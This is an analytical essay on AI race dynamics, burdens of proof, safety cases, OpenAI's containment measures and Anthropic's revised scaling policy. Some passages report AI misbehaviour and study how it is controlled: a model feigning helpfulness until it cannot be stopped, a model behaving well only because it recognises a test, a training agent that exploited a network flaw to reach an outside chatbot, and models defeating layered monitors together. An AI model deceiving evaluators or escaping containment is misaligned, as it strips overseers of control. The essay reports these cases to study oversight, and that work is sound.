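A lab that quits alone achieves little in a prisoner's dilemma or among tigers. So Karnofsky could be wrong about Anthropic's rivals and still be right that they would keep going if Anthropic quit. His mistake would be misjudging how much effort to put into an agreement. Anthropic's June statement puts it in the last row of the table. If several of its rivals belong there too, an agreement is well worth seeking.

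Karnofsky also made a bolder claim. He expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous, and who would ideally like it to move much more slowly, stayed away from AI companies. This was believable in July 2025. But if the statements of 2026 are sincere, that group now includes the heads of several leading labs, and their joint departure would cause much more than a slight delay. Karnofsky's estimate may still be about right if the statements are not sincere.

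### When a prediction helps to make itself true

The claim that others will build powerful AI anyway can help cause what it predicts. Suppose three labs would each slow down if they thought it more likely than not that the other two would do the same. At first they put the chance at 60%, so all three are prepared to slow down. Then a respected chief executive says that slowing down is untenable, and their estimate drops to 40%. All three race, which makes his claim true. His statement changed the outcome because each lab's decision depended on what it expected the others to do.

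One LessWrong reader of Amodei's January essay noticed that he is much more willing to accept uncertainty about machines than about governments. Amodei criticises pessimists for trusting neat theories about AI systems, which keep surprising everyone. Yet he is confident that no one could persuade authoritarian states to stop, which is also a forecast about something complicated and untested. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of this part of the essay "Oh Well Back To Racing" and complained that Amodei had not even discussed building the capacity to slow down later if necessary.

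Events have answered part of that complaint. By September Amodei was writing that "We must slow the pace", and in his November essay he proposed laws to govern it. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. But within eight months of calling a substantial slowdown untenable, he had asked for a slower pace, and important rivals had publicly agreed with him. Everyone should therefore be less confident in claims that rivals will never do something.

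Another version of the objection appeals to decision theory. Some philosophers hold that you should choose as if you were also choosing for everyone who reasons as you do. On this view, worried people who each join the race because the others will should consider what would happen if they all stayed out. Tallinn accepted that people could fairly criticise his investment on these grounds. Wei Dai, who turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, was more doubtful. He suspected that very few people's choices are linked to yours in this way, perhaps only those of your copies, which supports Karnofsky's view that his own withdrawal would tell him little about anyone else's. But investing in a company can also draw other people in by signalling approval of its plans. Dai said he stayed out of Anthropic partly to avoid sending that signal.

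### A race without careful labs

In his argument with Bensinger, Alexander described the world he thought MIRI would have created if it had got its way. Nobody would have founded Anthropic, and no safety-minded people would have joined other labs. Musk's xAI, Meta and OpenAI would be racing one another, and their safety work would consist of little more than stopping models from saying bad words. He thought the world would have gained a couple of years, but that this would have been pointless. He believed that people recognize the danger as AI becomes more capable, so delaying AI would have delayed that recognition by the same amount.

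Alexander therefore accepts a large figure for the time lost but gives that time almost no value, whereas Karnofsky relies more on the time lost being small. (Their cases also differ, since Alexander removes the worried people from the start and Karnofsky removes them in 2025.) Alexander's point about waking up has some support, because it took a security breach to alarm Altman. But people can also use extra years for research and negotiation, which take time however alert everyone is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small will probably take many years of slowdown and an international agreement. The years before AI systems arrive matter less if those systems end up doing most of the alignment research, as Karnofsky hopes.

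Alexander may also exaggerate how careless the other labs would have been. Ellen argues that any company selling these models would have had to make them behave, because customers and regulators would have insisted. He points out that Microsoft's staff had to do this after an early chatbot, Sydney, alarmed the public. Such pressure gives companies a reason to fix visible faults, but not necessarily to study whether a future model might deceive them, so Alexander's careful staff probably did add something.

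One of Alexander's examples is less convincing. He counted the company of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as a well-funded alignment project. Shlegeris asked why he believed this, and another commenter said that the company had published nothing about its plans for alignment. Money that a founder raises in the name of safety should count as a benefit only if it pays for safety work.

The most straightforward defence of careful labs came from a reader who replied to Ellen. The reader argued that if people who worry about AI refuse to build it, the main result is that less worried people build it, and any slowdown is a smaller effect. Refusing would clearly change who takes part when a company decides whether to release a model, but the effect on overall risk depends on how much worried people could achieve in those decisions.

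### Did the pessimists feed the race too?

Alexander also argued that the pessimists had themselves contributed to racing. He said that MIRI had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Altman and Musk into AI, and stirred up excitement about superintelligence in Silicon Valley. He thought that investors were less likely to hear MIRI's warning that superintelligence would destroy the world than its message that superintelligence would be immensely powerful. He called MIRI "directly responsible for all of our current problems", though he said that he did not really want to reopen an old quarrel.

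Shlegeris thought this was quite unfair, but said he did not fully understand what Alexander was trying to say. He did not give his reasons, but some are obvious. Warning that a technology may kill everyone is very different from building it, and MIRI could not control which half of its message people acted on. The phrase "all of our current problems" is also far too strong.

Alexander's accusation is also hard to reconcile with the usual excuse for careful labs, that others would have built powerful AI anyway. If so, others would also have introduced DeepMind to some funders, and anyone who excuses Anthropic on those grounds has to excuse MIRI too. MIRI may deserve a little more blame because it was early and the field was small, so one introduction could have made more difference. But the same reasoning also increases the blame for the people who scaled up GPT-3 while Google was hesitating.

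If Alexander has the history right, alarming messages can encourage a race, which complicates the charge that optimism is to blame. A founder who wants to build superintelligence has to believe that it will be enormously powerful and that people have a decent chance of surviving it. The pessimists may have persuaded some founders that it would be powerful, but they argued forcefully that people would not survive. A founder who left their talks eager to build it must have gotten the optimism about survival from somewhere else.

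### Fear of rivals and hope about alignment

Hope about alignment gives a lab a reason to build advanced AI, but without rivals it could take as long as it liked. Fear of rivals gives it a reason to hurry. A lab with no hope of aligning its AI would still gain nothing by finishing first, unless it thought a rival's uncontrolled AI would be even worse than its own. Fear of rivals can also move people who think alignment is a long way off. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, but if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing.

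The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a rough way to compare the two. With two teams and the same assumptions as before, the chance of disaster depends on their enmity, or how much each minds the other winning on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Teams judge the danger correctly | Teams underestimate it by a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 25% |
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 75% |

Doubling the enmity adds 50 points, while this amount of overoptimism adds 25, but the comparison depends on the amounts chosen. Underestimating the danger by a third would do as much damage as doubling the enmity. A lab could also have both problems at once, by persuading itself that its rivals are monsters and that its own safety measures will probably work.

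In public, Amodei now relies at least as much on fear of rivals as on optimism. His reasons in November for not pausing were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Critics call that last belief complacent. If he kept it and no longer feared rivals, he could still justify building AI, but would have a much harder time justifying the speed. Critics who want labs to slow down might therefore achieve more by showing that rivals, including those in China, would slow down too than by making developers more pessimistic about alignment.

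## Who must prove what before a powerful model is built

Optimism about alignment could shift the burden of proof away from developers, even if everyone stayed as anxious and hard-working as before. If officials and executives come to think that building a powerful model is acceptable until someone proves it will end in disaster, a developer can go ahead whenever the evidence is unclear, as evidence about superhuman AI nearly always is.

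This worry involves two burdens of proof. One is about belief, and whoever bears it must argue for or against the claim that doom is nearly certain. The other is about action, and whoever bears it must show that a system is safe before anyone builds it.

In his 2023 essay, Karnofsky discussed only who must justify their beliefs about AI risk, and he put that burden on the people who predict doom. He wrote that he could imagine being about 70% confident in Soares's view that AI is dangerous by default after a lot more thought, but he doubted that most people had grounds for certainty. We can't infer from this whether developers should build a powerful model, because pessimists can fail to show that disaster is 99% likely even when everyone agrees that it is far too likely to risk.

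### What "not proven deadly" is worth

An engineer who wants to build a bridge has to show that it will carry the load. The official who reviews the plans can refuse to approve them even if she can't say how the bridge would collapse. Drug companies bear the same burden of proof, and simple arithmetic shows why.

A lack of evidence of harm is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for harm. Suppose 30 people take a new drug and none of them dies. Nobody has proven the drug deadly, but a drug that killed 9.5% of patients would still get through a trial of that size without a death about one time in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the trial therefore can't rule out a drug that kills nearly one patient in ten. If 3,000 people take the drug and none of them dies, the highest death rate the trial can't rule out falls to about 0.1%.

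With AI takeover, the search itself may fail. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that the best strategy for an AI that wanted power might be to do nothing suspicious, and to be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of so much that it was too late to stop it. A model with a clean record could therefore be aligned or be waiting to act. The misbehaviour of 2026 shows that some models don't wait, but we can learn little from it about any that do.

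The two burdens also differ in how much proof they require. Suppose a regulator would license a technology only if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000. An optimist who persuades a pessimist to lower their estimate of that chance from 99% to 50% has won the argument about belief, but a 50% risk is still 5,000 times the regulator's limit.

For most inventions, Karnofsky would expect the people who want to stop them to justify doing so. He told 80,000 Hours he wished society would go ahead with many technologies it now regulates heavily and deal with problems as they came up. He made an exception for AI because people may be about to create the second species ever that can transform the world and invent its own technology.

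### The same odds for a fugitive and an engineer

Someone fleeing a forest fire reaches an old footbridge that has a 50% chance of holding. If staying means certain death, those odds are a reason to hope and to cross. But if an engineer asked the nearest town for a permit to build a new bridge with the same odds, the town would refuse, and it would still refuse if the odds were 90%.

The decisions differ because they depend on what would happen otherwise. Let p be the chance that people survive if they go ahead, and q the chance if they don't. In the fire, q is 0, so any p above 0 is enough. In the town, q is close to 1, so p must be very close to 1 too, unless the bridge would bring enormous benefits. Consent also matters, because the fugitive risks only their own life, while the engineer would risk the lives of people who never agreed to it. Regulators reason similarly when they approve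 harsh cancer drugs for patients who know the risks and would otherwise die.

Karnofsky's roughly even odds are a forecast for people who can't control how carefully AI is developed. For them the forecast is good news, at least compared with near-certain doom. But a developer who cited those odds in an application for a permit to build a powerful model would be refused at once.

Labs that expect others to build powerful AI anyway are in effect claiming that the danger exists whether or not they take part. Suppose five labs are building it, and humanity's chance of survival is 50% if they all continue, 49% if the most careful one leaves and 99% if they all stop. The careful lab stays because leaving would lower the chance from 50% to 49%. An authority with power over all five would stop them, since that would raise it to 99%. A town would not accept an engineer's excuse that someone worse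 will build the bridge if he doesn't, because the town can refuse the worse engineer too. AI labs can make this excuse because no authority can yet refuse them all.

The chance that a powerful model will be fine does not justify building it without the further claim that nobody can stop other developers from building one. Bensinger complains that some people in AI accept that claim far too easily.

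### Bensinger's double standard

In his April 2026 post, Bensinger accused Amodei and the "cluster" around Open Philanthropy of applying opposite burdens of proof to technical and political hopes. He said they behave as though they have alignment under control unless someone proves the problem intractable, but assume that governments can't coordinate unless someone proves that they can. He added that they then see no harm in making coordination harder. No mature engineering discipline, he said, lets a builder proceed just because critics can't prove that the product will kill a lot of people.

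Shlegeris answered that Open Philanthropy's researchers did not think this way, but that it was "somewhat reasonable" to accuse Anthropic of it.

Amodei's own statements support the first half of the charge fairly well. His promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible lets the company keep building while the argument about alignment is unresolved. Shlegeris also saw in Anthropic's leaders a reluctance to speculate about unseen dangers. That reluctance further lightens the developer's burden of proof, because if a danger appears only in more capable systems, no one can collect data on it until someone has built one.

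The second half fits less well, because Amodei's presumption was against a deal with China, and he was optimistic about deals between companies. He did call a substantial slowdown untenable in January 2026. But in a passage that Alexander quoted, he thought the main difficulty was getting an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries, which would be very hard. If the United States simply withheld chips from China, the question would be between him and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out.

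People can also have good reason to hold two claims to different standards if the evidence differs. Bensinger pointed out that governments have often cooperated to ban things much less dangerous than superintelligent AI. Alexander called this too glib. He doubted that anyone had ever banned something as valuable and as far along as AI well enough for others to copy the method. He may be right, but nobody has ever aligned a superhuman AI either, so if the lack of a precedent counts against a treaty, it also counts against alignment.

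The heavier burden of proof should fall on the plan whose failure would do more harm. Suppose alignment and an international agreement each have a 50% chance of working. A government that tries to negotiate and fails loses some time and diplomatic effort. A lab that builds superhuman AI and fails to align it may kill everyone. Presuming that alignment will work and that an agreement won't therefore puts the burden on the wrong side. The main exception is a country or lab that slows down before its rivals have agreed to anything, since it may hand the lead to someone more careless. But it can negotiate without slowing down first.

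OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, no longer talks as though agreement were impossible. In September 2026, its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* backed slowing frontier AI development through joint action by the labs, government measures and international collaboration. Proposals like these don't show that governments will agree, but they make it harder for a lab to justify pressing on by claiming that agreement is impossible.

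### Rejecting the inference and still supplying it

Alexander answered Bensinger partly by citing Karnofsky, who had said that if everyone thought as he did, the world would probably pause AI development and then require "a really strong safety case before you move forward". Developers would then have the burden of proving that it was safe to proceed.

Karnofsky had taken much the same position in *We're Not Ready* (2023), written seven months after his essay on success without dignity. He considered a ban on going beyond the most capable models of the day until someone had a convincing, scientific way to limit the risk. He thought such a ban would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at home, no sign yet of enforcement abroad and no limits on the production of better chips. He expected the ban itself to help with enforcement by showing other countries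 how serious the matter was. This is close to the reverse of the double standard, because Karnofsky was willing to act before anyone had proved that governments could coordinate but wanted developers to wait for evidence of safety.

He also told 80,000 Hours that he saw no way to make the risk really low without government policy. He said that the science of making AI safe was immature, and that high assurance would require getting out of the race and making everyone follow the same rules.

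Karnofsky doesn't accept that developers may build a powerful AI model because it might be fine, but other people can still use his estimate to argue that. In most places, developers can go ahead with such a model unless someone stops them, whereas a bridge can't be built until an official approves it. Where the law lets developers build by default, any doubt about the danger helps them, whatever the person who raised it intended.

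At a hearing on a bill that would require a licence to train the largest models, a lobbyist might tell the committee that even people who have worried about AI for years think it will probably turn out all right. That would make Karnofsky's roughly even odds sound better than they are, and it would omit that Karnofsky would probably like the bill. A legislator who heard only this might conclude that the case for a licence is unproven. The same legislator might vote for the bill if the lobbyist said AI was "about as likely as not to go well".

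Moderates can make their odds harder to quote out of context by saying in the same sentence whether anyone should be allowed to take the risk. "We have a fair chance, and nobody should be allowed to take a risk this large" is not much longer than "we have a fair chance". Karnofsky warned against relaxing in his 2023 essay, but didn't say he would welcome a ban until a later post.

The words "if everyone" raise a harder problem. Karnofsky would impose the burden on all developers together but does not demand that one lab accept it alone. This is consistent, just as someone can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money. Bensinger set a stricter standard for engineers, a "sacred responsibility" not to build things that will harm others. Such a responsibility doesn't lapse because a competitor ignores it. An engineer who signs off on a bridge she thinks may well fall can't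 defend herself by saying she campaigned for better building codes. But her refusal would normally stop the bridge or at least alert the authorities, while Karnofsky expects a single lab's refusal to do neither. Whether the duty still holds when refusing changes little is a moral question that no estimate of alignment's difficulty can settle.

### What a safety case has to show

The safety case that Karnofsky wants is a standard tool in other dangerous industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer would have to justify making a model as well as releasing it. It takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone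 still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's practice has moved in this direction. Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company would not deploy a model that reached a "High" level of dangerous capability until it had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the "Critical" level, the same duty applied during development. This duty applied only after the company had found that a model was dangerously capable. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

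The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. These documents would not yet have to be full safety cases, which the paper called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that full safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

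OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out the company's current requirements for itself. According to a detailed summary in Japanese, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and again before public release. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI can stop training or withhold the release.

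OpenAI does not think anyone can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so its argument for training a model rests on containment and monitoring. The company trains frontier models without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors everything the models do. Because these safeguards have to work even if the model is misaligned, the expectation that alignment will probably be manageable is not supposed to count as evidence at this stage.

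Optimism can influence decisions more at the next stage, when staff start using a model for real work and it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI then relies less on containment and more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Before allowing this use, it tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model behaves. Since a model may behave well only because it recognises the test, reviewers have to decide how far to trust a good result. A reviewer who already expects alignment to be manageable will trust it sooner.

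OpenAI's general answer is to use several defences, so that if one fails another can catch the problem. It lists four: alignment, isolation, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring by people who can step in. Suppose each misses a tenth of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, only 1 dangerous action in 10,000 gets past all four. But if 1 in 100 comes from a model that has worked out how to beat all four at once, slightly more than 1 in 100 gets through, about a hundred times as many. A convincing safety case has to show that the defences don't fail together, which is much harder than testing them one at a time.

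Containment has already failed more than once. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job. A safety case written the day before would presumably have described the agent as cut off from the internet. OpenAI paused its most capable models and added two independent barriers. It now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

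OpenAI still largely approves its own models. An internal advisory group can examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's leaders could reject the group's advice. In November, OpenAI began giving outsiders a closer look. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules about conflicts of interest and publication. These assessments make it harder for the company to fool itself, but they fall far short of review by an outside authority that can refuse permission to build a model.

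On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a shared version of the rule in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence a lab would need to pass it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary that shares OpenAI's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

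That criticism is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman accept that developers have to demonstrate safety before going further. But they have not said how strong the demonstration must be, and someone who expects things to go well will tend to accept a weaker one.

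## Anthropic's scaling policy as a test case

In 2023 Anthropic published the conditions it would have to meet before building more dangerous models. In February 2026 it loosened them, and Karnofsky led the rewrite. This is the best-documented case of a safety standard changing with a leading optimist involved, so it is a good place to look for the harm critics expect optimism to cause.

### The promise to pause

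The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's published policy on which safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. A chess program was at level 1. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at level 2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

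Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below. Anthropic said it would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures.

The company also planned how to stop training before a model became dangerous. It would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it quadrupled, and it would design the tests to give a warning with a sixfold margin. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units of computing power, the warning should come at 100. If the model passes a test at 99 units, the next test comes at 396, still short of 600. If a test gave a warning and the safeguards were not ready, training would stop. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

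The first version of the policy gave Anthropic little room to use competitors as an excuse. The company could imagine loosening its rules in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. It added in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

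In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), Anthropic said it was "unilaterally adopting" its RSP and called the commitment to pause perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. Its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, but Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental.

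### The exception for competitors

The second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, pointed out that the second version also contained a much wider exception. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and press the American government to regulate. The reasoning was that Anthropic would add little to a danger that already existed, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 footnote.

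Anthropic loosened other requirements too. In 2024 it dropped the fixed sixfold margin because nobody could measure it reliably. It also raised the longest interval between tests from three months to six because the shorter one had made teams rush. In March 2025 it gave up its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May it activated its level 3 safeguards for the first time and decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. The company gave reasons for each change, some of them good, and also added requirements. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that requirements had changed when they became inconvenient.

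One of the new requirements was that once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confirming this was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and replaced the policy two weeks later.

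### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

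Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following those industry recommendations on its own. They include protecting the most capable models from theft by states and making a strong argument that a model able to automate AI research will not cause a catastrophe. Under version 2 of the policy, Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case about misalignment itself, subject to the exception for competitors.

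Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, such as the filters that block help with biological weapons. Williams and Freund stress that the policy rewrite did not weaken any of them.

The main additions were a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists nonbinding public goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months. The reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and the more dangerous internal ones. In them, Anthropic has to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if competitors' models make its own contribution to that risk small. If it relies heavily on the comparison with competitors to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report.

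An appendix also retains a promise to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

| Version | When Anthropic would hold back | How competitors affect this |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever its safeguards fell behind | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency |
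| 2.0 (October 2024) | Whenever it lacked adequate safeguards | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | When a highly capable model lacked strong enough safeguards | The promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict rules, which it might relax if competitors were careless. It now starts with looser rules and tightens them if competitors are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, which Anthropic admits will often be the case, because the looser rules then stay in place instead of the strict ones.

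Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April it clarified that it could still pause in other circumstances, and by July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where the appendix did not require it. The July version also raised the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would not count it as crossed if the pace of AI progress held steady, even if that pace was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools.

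Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because they had already thought Anthropic unlikely to pause, and preferred honesty about that to a promise the company would not keep. They also valued the new reports, though Anthropic still largely assesses itself. They still worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar policies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports, and thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

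### Karnofsky's account

In a post published the same day, Karnofsky wrote that he took "significant responsibility" for the change and had been pushing for it for about a year. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, with the RSP as his main task. He said he was excited about the new policy and did not regard it as a sad necessity. By his account, he mainly wanted to correct design flaws, and neither a rise in the danger nor a recent loss of hope in regulation had prompted the rewrite.

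Politics still matters a great deal to Karnofsky's argument. He helped METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea of such policies in 2023, when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak. He hoped companies' voluntary rules would become a minimum standard for laws. He wrote that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, and that METR's original proposal let a careful company keep going if others rushed ahead. Governments then showed much less interest in slowing AI down than he had hoped.

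One reader replied that Europe already had such a rule. Under its code of practice, companies should proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the major developers had said they would comply. But a company that makes this judgement itself has much the same freedom that version 3.0 gives Anthropic.

Karnofsky also thought the old policy had created good incentives when it set ambitious but achievable goals. For example, it had pushed many departments to cooperate on making Claude harder to trick into helping with weapons. But he believed the next levels would require the company to protect its models from hackers working for governments. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching those levels within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build such defences in time without pausing, possibly for years.

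This gave the company a strong incentive to conclude that its models had not reached those levels. Karnofsky said he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that they lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track, though he didn't think the company had made unreasonable judgements. He compared the Roadmap to aiming for a personal best in a five-kilometre run, which makes him run faster than aiming for a world record.

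The pressure Karnofsky describes is a real defect, but any rule with serious consequences creates it. A drug company has a strong reason to play down side effects. Governments respond by having someone else examine the evidence, whereas Anthropic removed the consequence. Karnofsky would probably accept the comparison, since he wants AI regulation modelled on the rules for drugs. Until such regulation exists, his solution makes the company's reports more honest by making it easier for the company to admit danger and carry on.

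His third argument was that Anthropic would achieve little by stopping alone, because of what he called the "grey zone". Suppose the evidence shows only that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 10%. A company that has promised to stop unless the risk is clearly below 1% has to stop, but its competitors carry on if the government acts only when the risk is clearly above 5%. Anthropic had been in a similar position since May 2025, when it activated its level 3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk of its model helping people make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

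Karnofsky thought a lab that paused in the grey zone would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and help its competitors recruit and raise money. He added that the lab in the lead can most credibly propose slowing down. The argument is plausible, but it gives every lab a reason to get ahead before it proposes a slowdown.

### What would make him stop

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic should pause alone in some circumstances. He wrote that a unilateral pause could be right because of its consequences or on other moral grounds, and that he had a private document describing when he would favour one. Such a pause might be meant to "sound the alarm", if the evidence and the political situation made people likely to listen. He also said he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide slowdown looked like a real alternative.

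He refused to turn these conditions into a commitment because he doubted he could define them well enough in advance. Too much depends on what evidence a lab can present and who will find it convincing. He also expected that Anthropic would first believe its systems were dangerous well before it could persuade anyone else.

This is a coherent position, but outsiders cannot hold him to a private document. They cannot tell whether the company has passed a point where he once thought it should stop, or whether he has moved that point. He has said he may adapt the document for the public, and publishing it would reduce the problem without binding Anthropic to anything.

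### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Some told him they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from government hackers. He called the change a meaningful breaking of a promise but excused Karnofsky, who had always described the policy to him more cautiously.

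His best-known example was an earlier exchange with Evan Hubinger. When a critic complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. After version 3.0 came out, Hubinger said he had only claimed that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. He had also written that such policies would succeed mainly by becoming regulation, and he agreed that people should have less faith in them now that this looked extremely unlikely.

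Hubinger's defence is a fair reading of his own words, but it does little to defend the company. As Habryka replied, a critic who asks when a lab would pause wants to know what it would do, and a lab that can change its conditions before they apply hasn't told them. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the quotation was a poor example but accepted much of the complaint. He said that the company and many of its staff, himself included, had shown poor judgement in making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

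LessWrong user aysja objected to Karnofsky's description of the change as the natural development of a first draft. Aysja wrote that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, not to remove the rule that certain dangers would trigger a pause, and that people had chosen careers because of that rule. Karnofsky answered that his other big projects had changed almost beyond recognition and that he had expected the same here. He was also surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what to whom.

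Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule. He still thought it had broken promises people relied on, which would make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. The new treatment of competitors especially worried him. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards once someone else had created the danger, but under the new version it could be the first to cross a threshold. That is true when competitors are close behind, but if Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, the appendix still requires it to wait.

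Yudkowsky said he had never had any faith in the policy. As far as he could recall, every AI company that had promised to do something safe and expensive later had broken that promise "as soon as the bill comes due". The one exception he gave was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with an ethics board, though Google then failed to honour the arrangement.

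Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wanted the company to accept the loss of trust that follows a broken promise, so that the next company would think harder before making one. Neither he nor the other critics were asking Anthropic to pause just because it had said it would.

### Did optimism or competition drive the change?

If Anthropic rewrote the policy because it believed alignment was manageable, we would expect it to have argued that the danger was smaller than it had feared, and to have relaxed mainly the rules about alignment. If it rewrote the policy because of competition, we would expect it to have pointed to its competitors and relaxed the rules that would slow it down most, while keeping its promises for situations in which nobody could overtake it.

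| | If optimism drove it | If competition drove it | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason given | The danger is smaller | Competitors will not stop | Said that competitors might not stop |
| Rules relaxed | Those about alignment | The most expensive ones | Relaxed rules on theft by states and on misalignment |
| Promises to delay | No special role for competitors | Kept where competitors are no threat | Kept them if it leads or if competitors are equally careful |
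| Advice to the industry | Less strict | Still strict | Kept it strict |

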